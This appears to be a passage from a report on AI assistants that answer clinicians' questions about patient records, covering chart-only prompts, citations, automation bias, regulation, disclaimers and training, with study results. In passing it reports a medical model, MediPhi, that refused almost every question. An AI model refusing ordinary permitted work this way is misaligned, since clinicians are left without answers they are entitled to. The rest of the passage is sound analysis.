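Stanford's team tried three versions of the prompt on five questions about each of 10 patients. A physician gave each of the 150 answers one point if it was accurate and complete, half a point if incomplete or of limited clinical use, and nothing if wrong or unhelpful. Stanford adopted the version with the highest total.

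This test measured the quality of the answers, not their effect on clinicians' judgement. A version that led clinicians to check the notes more often would have earned no extra points. The scoring may even have penalised cautious answers, because a physician could reasonably rate "the notes do not show this" as of limited use. The questions also covered diagnosis, the interpretation of findings and treatment planning, whereas most real users asked for summaries and single facts.

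The choice of questions also shows that a panel restricted to information in the chart can still give advice, because a clinician can ask it what to do next.

### What the restriction does and does not prevent

The table shows what could go wrong when the doctor in the example asks whether her patient takes a blood thinner.

| Problem | Example | Does the restriction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The answer mentions a stroke that nobody documented | Yes, if the model follows it |
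| Unrequested advice | The answer adds a general rule about how long to wait after the last dose | Yes, if the model follows it |
| Omission | The answer gives the March stop and leaves out the April restart | No |
| Outdated entry | The answer relies on an old medication list that someone copied into a newer note | No |
| Misread note | A dentist's note to pause apixaban for two days becomes "apixaban stopped" | No |
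| Inference from true facts | "He stopped apixaban in March, so his bleeding risk is normal" | Partly |
| Error in the chart | Someone entered another patient's medications | No |

ChatEHR's summaries contained some unsupported claims even though the prompt restricted the model to the patient's record. Shah and colleagues didn't compare them with summaries written without this restriction, so we can't tell how many unsupported claims it prevented.

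An answer restricted to the chart can still repeat an outdated entry, because old statements stay in the chart alongside new ones. Shah and colleagues list the handling of time among the technical problems they have yet to solve. The data the model receives can also be out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), ChatEHR's developers first used a reporting database that updated once a night and later switched to near-real-time data. With the nightly database, an answer could have matched every record the model had and still missed a drug that a doctor prescribed that morning.

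A summary can subtly misstate the chart by turning a "probable" diagnosis into a definite one, which Stanford's automated check counts as an inaccuracy. The disease is named in the chart, but the summary makes it seem that the patient has a condition the doctors only suspected.

Splitting the work between model calls could also cause errors. Stanford HAI explains that ChatEHR speeds up its answers by sending different kinds of data, such as medications and lab results, to parallel model calls. If one call processes the medication orders and another processes the letters, the software can detect the conflict about apixaban only when it combines their results.

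Inferences are harder to classify because the prompt includes instructions to interpret the chart but not to make assumptions. For example, an answer might read, "The patient stopped apixaban in March, so his bleeding risk is normal." The chart shows that he stopped the drug, but his bleeding risk also depends on his platelet count, liver function and other drugs. A doctor who knows that the panel uses only the chart may think a colleague recorded both claims there.

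### Errors already in the chart

A model drawing on medical knowledge might flag a recorded dose that is ten times too high. Under Stanford's prompt, the model should report the dose as written, so the restriction removes one possible way of catching errors in the chart.

Many models might not have caught them anyway. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether models recognise false medical advice. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes how doctors inserted single false recommendations into real discharge letters, such as advice to drink a glass of cold milk daily to soothe the oesophagus. The researchers also used health myths from the online forum Reddit and invented patient cases.

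The models accepted the false advice as true in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge letter and in about 8.9% when it appeared in the Reddit posts. They were more likely to accept a statement if the text added that a senior clinician had confirmed it. Most of the other misleading arguments, such as an appeal to the statement's popularity, made them less likely to accept it.

The gap between letters and Reddit posts may not be due to the medical style alone. The posts contained real myths, which models may have seen debunked many times, while doctors had made up the advice in the letters. The models also varied widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements across all the material, whereas the much smaller Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical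 Misinformation* notes that larger models generally did better. The newest models may therefore accept fewer false statements.

Dennstädt reports that the study included 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

A chart panel is sometimes right to repeat a false statement. If a doctor asks what the discharge letter recommended, the correct answer includes the advice to drink cold milk. But telling the doctor that the patient should drink milk, without attributing the advice to the letter, presents it as sound instead of leaving the doctor to judge it.

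False advice also differs from a false fact about a patient in how clinicians can detect it. They can use medical knowledge to question the advice about milk, but not to determine whether this man takes apixaban. They will discover a wrong entry about that only if another record contradicts it or someone asks his family or pharmacy.

### When "not in the record" becomes "did not happen"

Even a correct answer can mislead a clinician who forgets which records she loaded. Suppose it is 10 June, and the cardiologist stopped apixaban on 12 March and restarted it on 20 April. The clinician picks the last 30 days in ChatEHR's opening menu, which starts after both changes, perhaps because a short record loads faster. Most ChatEHR answers arrive within 20 seconds, but answers about large records can take up to 50, and about two thirds of that time is spent assembling the record.

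Her selection runs from 11 May to 10 June and includes a visit for a sprained ankle and the notes from last night, when the patient was too confused to list his medications. She asks whether he is on a blood thinner. As its prompt instructs, the model answers that the notes do not mention one and that the information may be outside the selected time range.

Everything in the panel's answer is true, and the first part fits the summary. If he stopped the drug in March, she would expect no mention of it in May or June. She skims the second part, which she has seen in many other answers, and concludes that he is not on a blood thinner.

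Some invented numbers show how little the answer should have reassured her. Let *p* be the share of similar patients who take a blood thinner, and *s* the chance that the loaded records mention the drug if a patient takes it. If the records never mention a current blood thinner for patients who don't take one, then

$$P(\text{takes the drug}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If 60 of 100 such patients take a blood thinner, and the last 30 days of records mention the drug for only half of those 60, the panel will find no mention for 30 patients who take it and 40 who don't. The chance that a patient without a mention takes the drug is then 30/70, or 43%, compared with 60% before she asked. If she had loaded the whole record and it mentioned the drug for 57 of the 60, the chance would be 3/43, or 7%, even though the panel's answer could have the same wording.

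ChatEHR already logs the data sources and time range of every session, so the software could print them above each answer. The doctor would then read, for example, that the panel had searched notes and lab results from 11 May to 10 June, but not medication orders or outside records. This notice would probably be harder to overlook than a general warning, because it would change with each search. The panel could also load the whole record by default, but the doctor would wait longer.

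### Adding medical references

Ambience's Chart Chat draws on sources beyond the patient's chart. Pennic (2025), in *Ambience Healthcare Launches Chart Chat, an AI Copilot for Epic EHRs*, reports that it also uses notes from the current visit, BMJ Best Practice, medical literature and databases from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can also calculate risk scores, including CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation.

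Reference material is useful to include because it can explain what a finding means. Without it, a clinician who wants an explanation may ask a general chatbot that has no information about the patient. Shah and colleagues report that some users familiar with consumer chatbots expected ChatEHR to reason over complex data.

However, outside knowledge makes it harder to tell where the facts end and advice begins. The doctor might ask these questions one after another:

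| Question | What the answer requires | How she could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "When did he last take apixaban?" | The chart | Open the medication record |
| "What is his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score?" | The chart and a published formula | Check each item and add up the points |
| "How long after the last dose is a lumbar puncture safe?" | A guideline | Read the guideline |
| "Has he waited long enough?" | The chart and the guideline | Check both, and how the model combined them |
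| "Should I do it now?" | All of this, plus the danger of waiting | Use her own clinical judgement |

Each question follows from the one before, and the panel may answer all five in the same tone. By the last question, the doctor is asking for clinical advice, so the experiments on wrong diagnostic advice are more relevant than the evidence on looking up facts.

Gaps in the chart can also make calculated scores wrong. A 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure scores 2 on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, with one point for his age and one for his blood pressure. An earlier stroke adds two more points. If the only record of the stroke is at another hospital, the panel will calculate 2 instead of 4, and the doctor won't find the error by checking the arithmetic.

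### The American test for decision support

The difference between facts and advice also affects whether American law treats a panel as a medical device. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

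1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as notes and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software needs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the clinician. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the clinician cannot tell which information from the record it considered. A panel that gave advice without showing the time range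 of the records it used would have a similar weakness.

The guidance seems to treat the doctor's questions differently. Software that only displays medical information is not decision support, and this exclusion might cover a panel that only shows her the April letter. A language model that selects and condenses notes arguably does more than display them, but the FDA also lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can stay outside the device rules if they meet all four criteria.

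Whether to do a lumbar puncture now is a time-sensitive question if the patient may have meningitis. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. National Law Review explains that the previous guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion. The current guidance ties urgency more closely to whether clinicians have time to check.

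Automation bias is part of the FDA's reasoning. The agency defines it much as researchers do, distinguishing commission errors from omission errors. It also states that the bias increases in urgent situations, citing one paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. Research on workload has given mixed results, so this claim is less certain than the agency implies. But a doctor without time to open the notes cannot verify the answer, whether or not urgency makes her more biased.

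A weakness of the fourth criterion is that a panel could meet it even if clinicians checked almost nothing, because the criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible. Clinicians might behave like the students in the Australian prescribing experiment, who rarely opened the drug reference. The FDA notes that some developers may need to do usability testing, which could reveal this problem if the testers recorded which notes people opened.

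### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 applies to a panel only if the panel counts as high-risk, for example because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A panel that recommends treatment seems more likely to be a medical device than one that only retrieves notes, so the distinction between facts and advice probably matters in Europe too.

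The Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws. The later date applies to most medical devices that use AI, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Commission had proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them in, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

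Panels in use before the relevant date may be exempt for longer, because the rules will cover such systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the language model behind a panel might count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A broader duty already applies to organisations that provide or use AI, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI and make informed decisions about it. Until July 2026, the Act required them to ensure this literacy, but the European Union relaxed the duty because it considered the stricter version unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones.

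## Citations to the source notes

Citations link statements in an AI answer to the notes or results that supposedly support them. They can make checking much faster, and in one small experiment they helped lay readers find errors in summaries of medical notes. But in an experiment with dermatology questions, physicians were much less likely to resist wrong advice when they thought its sources supported it. No hospital appears to have published how often clinicians open the citations in a panel's answers.

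### Forms of citation

The simplest citations name whole documents. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of heart-failure patients' records. Each summary ended with a list of the source notes and their dates. To check a statement, a physician had to scroll down to the list, find the note in the record and search it for the right passage. Physicians suggested adding references they could read by hovering over them.

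Other systems show the passage itself. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Duke's panel, Scout, where selecting a citation opens an evidence card with the lab result or the relevant part of the note. A short passage is quick to read but can leave out important context. If a dentist wrote "stop apixaban for two days before the extraction", a card that cut the sentence off after "apixaban" would seem to confirm that the patient had stopped the drug for good.

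The most precise links connect a sentence in the summary to a sentence in the source note. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) describe a tool that does this in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. When a clinician clicks any sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it, with the surrounding text still readable.

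### How the software finds the source

Some systems ask the model to name its sources as it writes. Others look for a source once the text is finished. The click-to-inspect tool combines the two, because it keeps a record of which note each summary sentence came from and then searches that note for the best match:

1. The software splits the note into sentences.
2. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists.
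3. The software compares the summary sentence with every sentence in the note and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It links the summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest score. It classes the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and as "unverified" if it is lower.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

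Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. Parambath and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.70 because it separated useful matches from weak ones in an internal review by clinicians. They did not formally validate the cutoff.

### Why similar wording is not proof of support

A high similarity score means that two sentences resemble each other, not that one supports the other. For example, if the summary contains "The patient stopped apixaban in March," the note sentences "We discussed stopping apixaban in March" and "He did not stop apixaban in March" would probably both score highly because they share the drug, the month and the verb. But the first records only a discussion, and the second contradicts the summary.

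The click-to-inspect software could also class a correct sentence as unverified, because it did not expand abbreviations or standardise medical terms. For example, a cardiologist might write "d/c Eliquis 3/12", which means that the patient stopped apixaban on 12 March. This supports the summary but looks very different from it.

Even a perfect match would not reveal the April letter, because the software searches only the note that the summary sentence came from. If it searched the whole record, it would probably still choose the March note because its wording is closer. *GenProve* (2026), which presents a method for generating text with sentence-level sources, warns of this "false sense of completeness". A model can cite a suitable source while leaving out evidence against its answer.

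Readers sometimes notice when a link is based only on similarity. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about documents such as police reports and scientific papers. One complained that the retrieved passages looked "more like a search result than provenance". When the passages were not enough, participants often went back to searching by keyword.

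A language model can instead match a claim to the passage it came from. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to link phrases in summaries to passages in medical notes. Medical experts found 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links were for hallucinated phrases in the summaries, which had no correct passage to link to.

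### Whether quotations support the claims

A panel could also quote the record word for word, so that the clinician can compare the claim with its evidence without opening the source note. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models quote their sources in *Verifiable by Construction*. The models answered 222 invented clinical questions using American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim.

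| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | After a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models copied text accurately but often quoted too little to support the whole claim. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to prevent pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported taking aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. Quotations almost never contradicted the claims.

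The last column shows that much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had already read. Partly supported claims are therefore often true, and a clinician who rejected them all would lose a lot of good information. Asking the models to support every point improved most of their results, but a gap remained. The judge agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims, though both annotators were also authors.

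Quotations from charts may do worse than quotations from guidelines, because charts are less tidy. A panel might write that the cardiologist stopped apixaban because of nosebleeds but quote only "apixaban stopped". The reason matters because a doctor who believes the drug caused bleeding may think it unlikely that anyone restarted it. If she checks only the drug and the date, she is likely to miss that the quotation doesn't support the reason.

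In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. According to Yeh and colleagues, the results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians document doses could spot the mistake. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication information word for word and does not calculate doses. In May, testers found a rare fault that could let Scout write an answer after losing its evidence. Duke now checks for evidence immediately before Scout writes the final answer.

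### Links that helped readers find errors

The *Traceable Text* experiment provides the clearest evidence that links can help. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council, to answer questions about medical notes shown beside AI summaries. Half the time, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

When the summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%. Each participant answered two such questions with links and two without, so the shares are 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40. When experts had corrected the summaries, the share rose from 75% to 90% with links, a difference that could be due to chance.

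The effect is large, but the conditions were favourable. A typical note had only about 300 words, and the questions directed readers to the disputed facts. The participants were not clinicians, who might have noticed more errors even without links. A doctor with a panel has to choose which facts to question, usually in a much longer record.

A full check is slow even with links. The experts who prepared the corrected summaries typically needed 10 to 25 minutes to check and fix a summary of about 150 words and its links.

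*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit outside medicine. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot's claims about data, including some that were deliberately wrong. They seemed to rate the wrong claims as less accurate when they saw citations showing the steps and results of the analysis than when they saw computer code or no explanation.

### The CORA experiment

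Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what physicians do after reading cited sources. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all but three of whom had finished their specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

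For each question, the physician first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had first been wrong (RAIR), and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong (RSR). These rates are averages, and physicians responded very differently depending on whether the advice seemed well supported.

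| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a wrong answer seemed to have a supporting source, and in 2 of 25 when it did not.

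Physicians had good reason to take supportive citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In the first row of the table, CORA was right in 121 disagreements and the physician in 23. Always switching to CORA's answer in these 144 cases would have given 121 correct answers, while the participants got 101.

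The published counts also imply that CORA's answers were right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have had a higher final score if they had copied all of them. Physicians rejected 33 of the 50 helpful corrections that seemed to lack support. Telling clinicians to distrust citations in general could therefore do more harm than good. It would be more useful to help them recognise passages that cover the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer.

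### Doubts about the CORA result

The experiment can't show that convincing citations caused physicians to accept wrong answers, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call its source supportive. In that case, the rating would partly reflect the decision to switch. Physicians also often disagreed about whether a passage supported an answer.

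The most worrying figure, 35% resistance to wrong advice that appeared to be supported, is based on only 23 decisions. If three more physicians had kept their answers, it would have been 48%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support, 79% to 100% without it) but do not overlap, so there is probably a real association, though its size is uncertain.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the citations may have made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice, or less likely to do so when the sources looked weak. Physicians may also have changed some answers simply because they thought again. Judging by the counts, in six decisions a physician abandoned a right answer even though CORA had given the same one.

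The physicians also had to rate every source, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A panel user can ignore the citations. The experiment therefore covers people who have looked at the evidence, and clinicians who see only a row of links may behave differently. The presence of a link may be enough to reassure some readers. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in AI answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

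CORA cited medical literature, not a patient's notes. Judging whether a textbook passage settles a question about treatment takes medical reasoning, whereas a note such as "apixaban stopped 12 March" needs little interpretation, so misleading citations may be easier to recognise in a chart. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. A chart, however, can contain a source that fully supports an outdated statement, as the March note does.

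### How often clinicians open citations

The click-to-inspect study shows that clinicians like precise links but does not report how often they used them. Parambath and colleagues tested the tool with 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians in video sessions of about half an hour. The participants reviewed summaries of two fictional charts and gave the tool an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. One said that seeing the exact line in the note "makes it much easier to trust the summary".

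Nobody knows whether the tool made participants' trust more accurate, because the study had no seeded errors and did not measure how quickly or how well participants checked statements. Two of the three authors founded the company behind the tool, and all three own shares in it. Participants said they wanted to check only important or unexpected statements, which would miss errors in statements that look ordinary.

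The heart-failure pilot gives a rough idea of how often physicians look beyond a summary with references. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with a summary as well. When they had a summary, they reported using only the summary for 69.5% of the questions. They were supposed to report using the record if they had opened it at all, even just to check, so they apparently didn't check it for most questions.

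How often physicians opened the record depended on the question. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of answers about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of answers about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something the summary mentions than to trust that something it omits is also missing from the record. This is encouraging because it means at least some physicians look for omissions when a question prompts them to.

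Physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly with access to the summary and 88.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the summaries had no seeded errors, so the pilot could not show how physicians would have handled a dangerous error. It also did not count how often physicians used the references, since they could open the record without them.

Scout should be able to provide much better data. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Yeh and colleagues report how long the answers took, what they cost and what users asked for. Like Gao and colleagues before them, they don't report how many evidence cards users opened.

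NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note in response to its own study, in which edited AI drafts still contained more confabulations than edited clinicians' texts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. This was a reasonable step, but no published results show whether clinicians open the links or now catch more errors. The hospital planned a randomised trial of the summary tool to measure note quality and time spent on notes.

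### When a citation leads to checking

Readers seem most likely to actually check an answer against its citation when they have a specific fact in mind and the source clearly conflicts with the answer. Both conditions were present for readers in the *Traceable Text* experiment. Clinicians are more likely to accept a citation in place of checking when they want reassurance and a link, or a passage on the right topic, seems to provide it.

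Whether opening a citation helps also depends on the type of error. The doctor in the example could find any of these when she checks a summary or panel answer:

| Error | What she finds if she opens the citation |
|---|---|
| The answer turns a dentist's two-day pause into a permanent stop | A note that conflicts with the answer, if the passage includes the words "for two days" |
| The answer mentions a stroke that nobody documented | No source, or a passage that does not mention a stroke |
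| The answer reports the March stop but not the April restart | A March note that confirms the answer |
| The answer leaves out a lung mass | Nothing, because there is no statement to cite |

In the third row, the doctor follows an accurate link, reads the note and verifies the statement about March. This gives her more reason to go ahead with the lumbar puncture, so the citation has made a dangerous mistake more convincing.

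For medications, a panel could reduce this risk by showing the newest entry about the same drug next to the cited one. If the software had loaded the April letter, the doctor would see it beside the March citation when she clicked, without having to suspect that a later letter existed. No study appears to have tested this design.

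## Disclaimers, training, accuracy cues and deciding first

Hospitals can also warn clinicians about AI errors, train them, show how reliable an answer is, or ask them to decide for themselves before showing the answer. Warnings and short courses are cheap, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians catch errors. Showing reliability and having clinicians decide first look more promising, although deciding first is a poor fit when clinicians open the panel because they haven't read the chart. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on a chart panel.

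### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is meant to remind readers that an answer may be wrong so that they check it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of language-model outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The product, rather than the model, therefore usually has to supply the reminder, often as a fixed line near the chat box.

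*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three fictional patients, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

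Most students ignored the advice anyway, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The result is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving or doubling the odds of a change. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice in particular.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants without medical training judged whether dark or light cells were more common in 60 images of tissue samples. A simulated AI labelled each sample and was wrong about ten of them. Before starting, some participants read a warning that AI systems can make incorrect recommendations.

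In one experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants made fewer of the AI's typical errors (15% against 24%), so the warning may have had some benefit, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

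*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for disclaimers. Its 400 participants, recruited online, answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about their context.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
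|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder | 71% | 44% |

Without the reminder, participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, but with it they were better at telling the two apart. The reminder did not have this effect when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each participant saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect the effect may not last in long-term use.

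A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were not reliably less convinced that they were in the right, nor reliably more willing to repair the relationship.

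The experiment involved advice about a quarrel, which is very different from answering a question about apixaban, and it could not rule out a very small benefit. Even so, a hospital should be wary of judging a disclaimer by asking clinicians whether it makes them more careful.

### Why a constant warning fades

People tend to stop noticing a message that never changes, which psychologists call habituation. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians describe this happening with medication alerts. One said that after reading an alert once, "I just know that this is not relevant to me". Another compared closing alerts to playing whack-a-mole.

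Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue, having too much information to sort through and seeing the same alert too often. Repetition is probably the main problem for disclaimers, because a line under a chat box takes almost no effort to ignore. A clinician who asks a panel three questions each working day would see that line about 700 times a year.

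Ignoring a warning is often reasonable. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, 5.5 million of them inappropriately. By that estimate, about nine in ten dismissals were appropriate. But the habit of dismissing harmless alerts carries over to dangerous ones, and the inappropriate dismissals led to an estimated 196,600 adverse drug events.

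A constant disclaimer has a further weakness that would remain even if clinicians read it every time. Let *e* be the share of a panel's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, and *f* the share of right answers that carry one. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{e\,h}{e\,h+(1-e)\,f}$$

If every answer carries the warning, *h* and *f* are both 1, and the result is *e*. If 2% of answers are wrong, an answer with the warning also has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the doctor learns nothing from the warning about whether this answer about apixaban is wrong.

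A disclaimer can help only if it makes clinicians check more answers against the record, where they can find out which are wrong. If it just makes them more suspicious, they will reject more good answers along with the bad. The students in the Australian prescribing experiment received a similar warning, but few of them checked when the alerts were wrong.

Disclaimers take almost no time. Their main drawback may be that hospitals and regulators count them as a safeguard and put less effort into better ones.

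### Training

Training could help by teaching clinicians what kinds of errors to expect and how to look for them. Hospitals already require some training before giving clinicians access to a panel. Stanford's clinicians had to watch a video before using ChatEHR, and Duke's had to complete an online course for Scout that took about 11 minutes on average.

The published results concern access and use. Yeh and colleagues report that 77.9% of the clinicians who completed Duke's course then used Scout, typically within two days. The course was evidently not much of a barrier, since 1,768 people used Scout for the first time in the 29 days after Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts. Neither hospital has reported whether trained clinicians catch more errors. A simple comparison with untrained clinicians would be difficult because everyone who gets access through these routes has had the training.

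The 2025 error trial in Lahore has the same limitation, since every physician in it had taken the 20-hour course on AI. Bad advice still influenced them after the course, but untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. They suggest that people who feel they understand how a system works may rely on it more.

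Practice with a good system can also make clinicians more enthusiastic without making them more careful. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI diagnostic advice in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. After an hour with the tool, the share of physicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. Nearly all said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their lists of possible diagnoses.

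It might be better to let clinicians see a panel make a mistake. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments in which people who saw an AI make early mistakes were less inclined to follow it afterwards, although a bad first impression can also put people off a useful tool. A course for panel users could include a chart in which the panel's answer cites a March note that a later letter contradicts. This would teach clinicians to look for newer entries, which is a more specific lesson than that AI can be wrong. It seems worth trying, but there is no evidence yet that the habit would last through months of correct answers.

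An 11-minute course for everyone with access to Scout would take about 1,500 hours of clinicians' time, and a 20-hour course would take about 166,000 hours. Hospitals would want strong evidence of a benefit before paying for the longer course.

### Accuracy cues

An accuracy cue shows the clinician how likely an answer is to be right. Some cues give the system's average performance, while others give a separate rating for each answer.

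Vicente and Matute tested average figures on 175 university students in another experiment with the tissue samples. The AI was actually wrong about 17% of the samples.

| What students read about the AI | Misclassified samples the AI had labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

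Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the error rate is better than emphasising the accuracy. The evidence is weak, because the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy did not differ significantly. Students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the work with the AI. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Kim and Song in which stating either the accuracy or the error rate made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

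The uninformed students later estimated that the AI had been wrong about 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate. Yet they had followed its bad advice more often than either of those groups, so people can evidently know how often a system fails without recognizing its individual errors.

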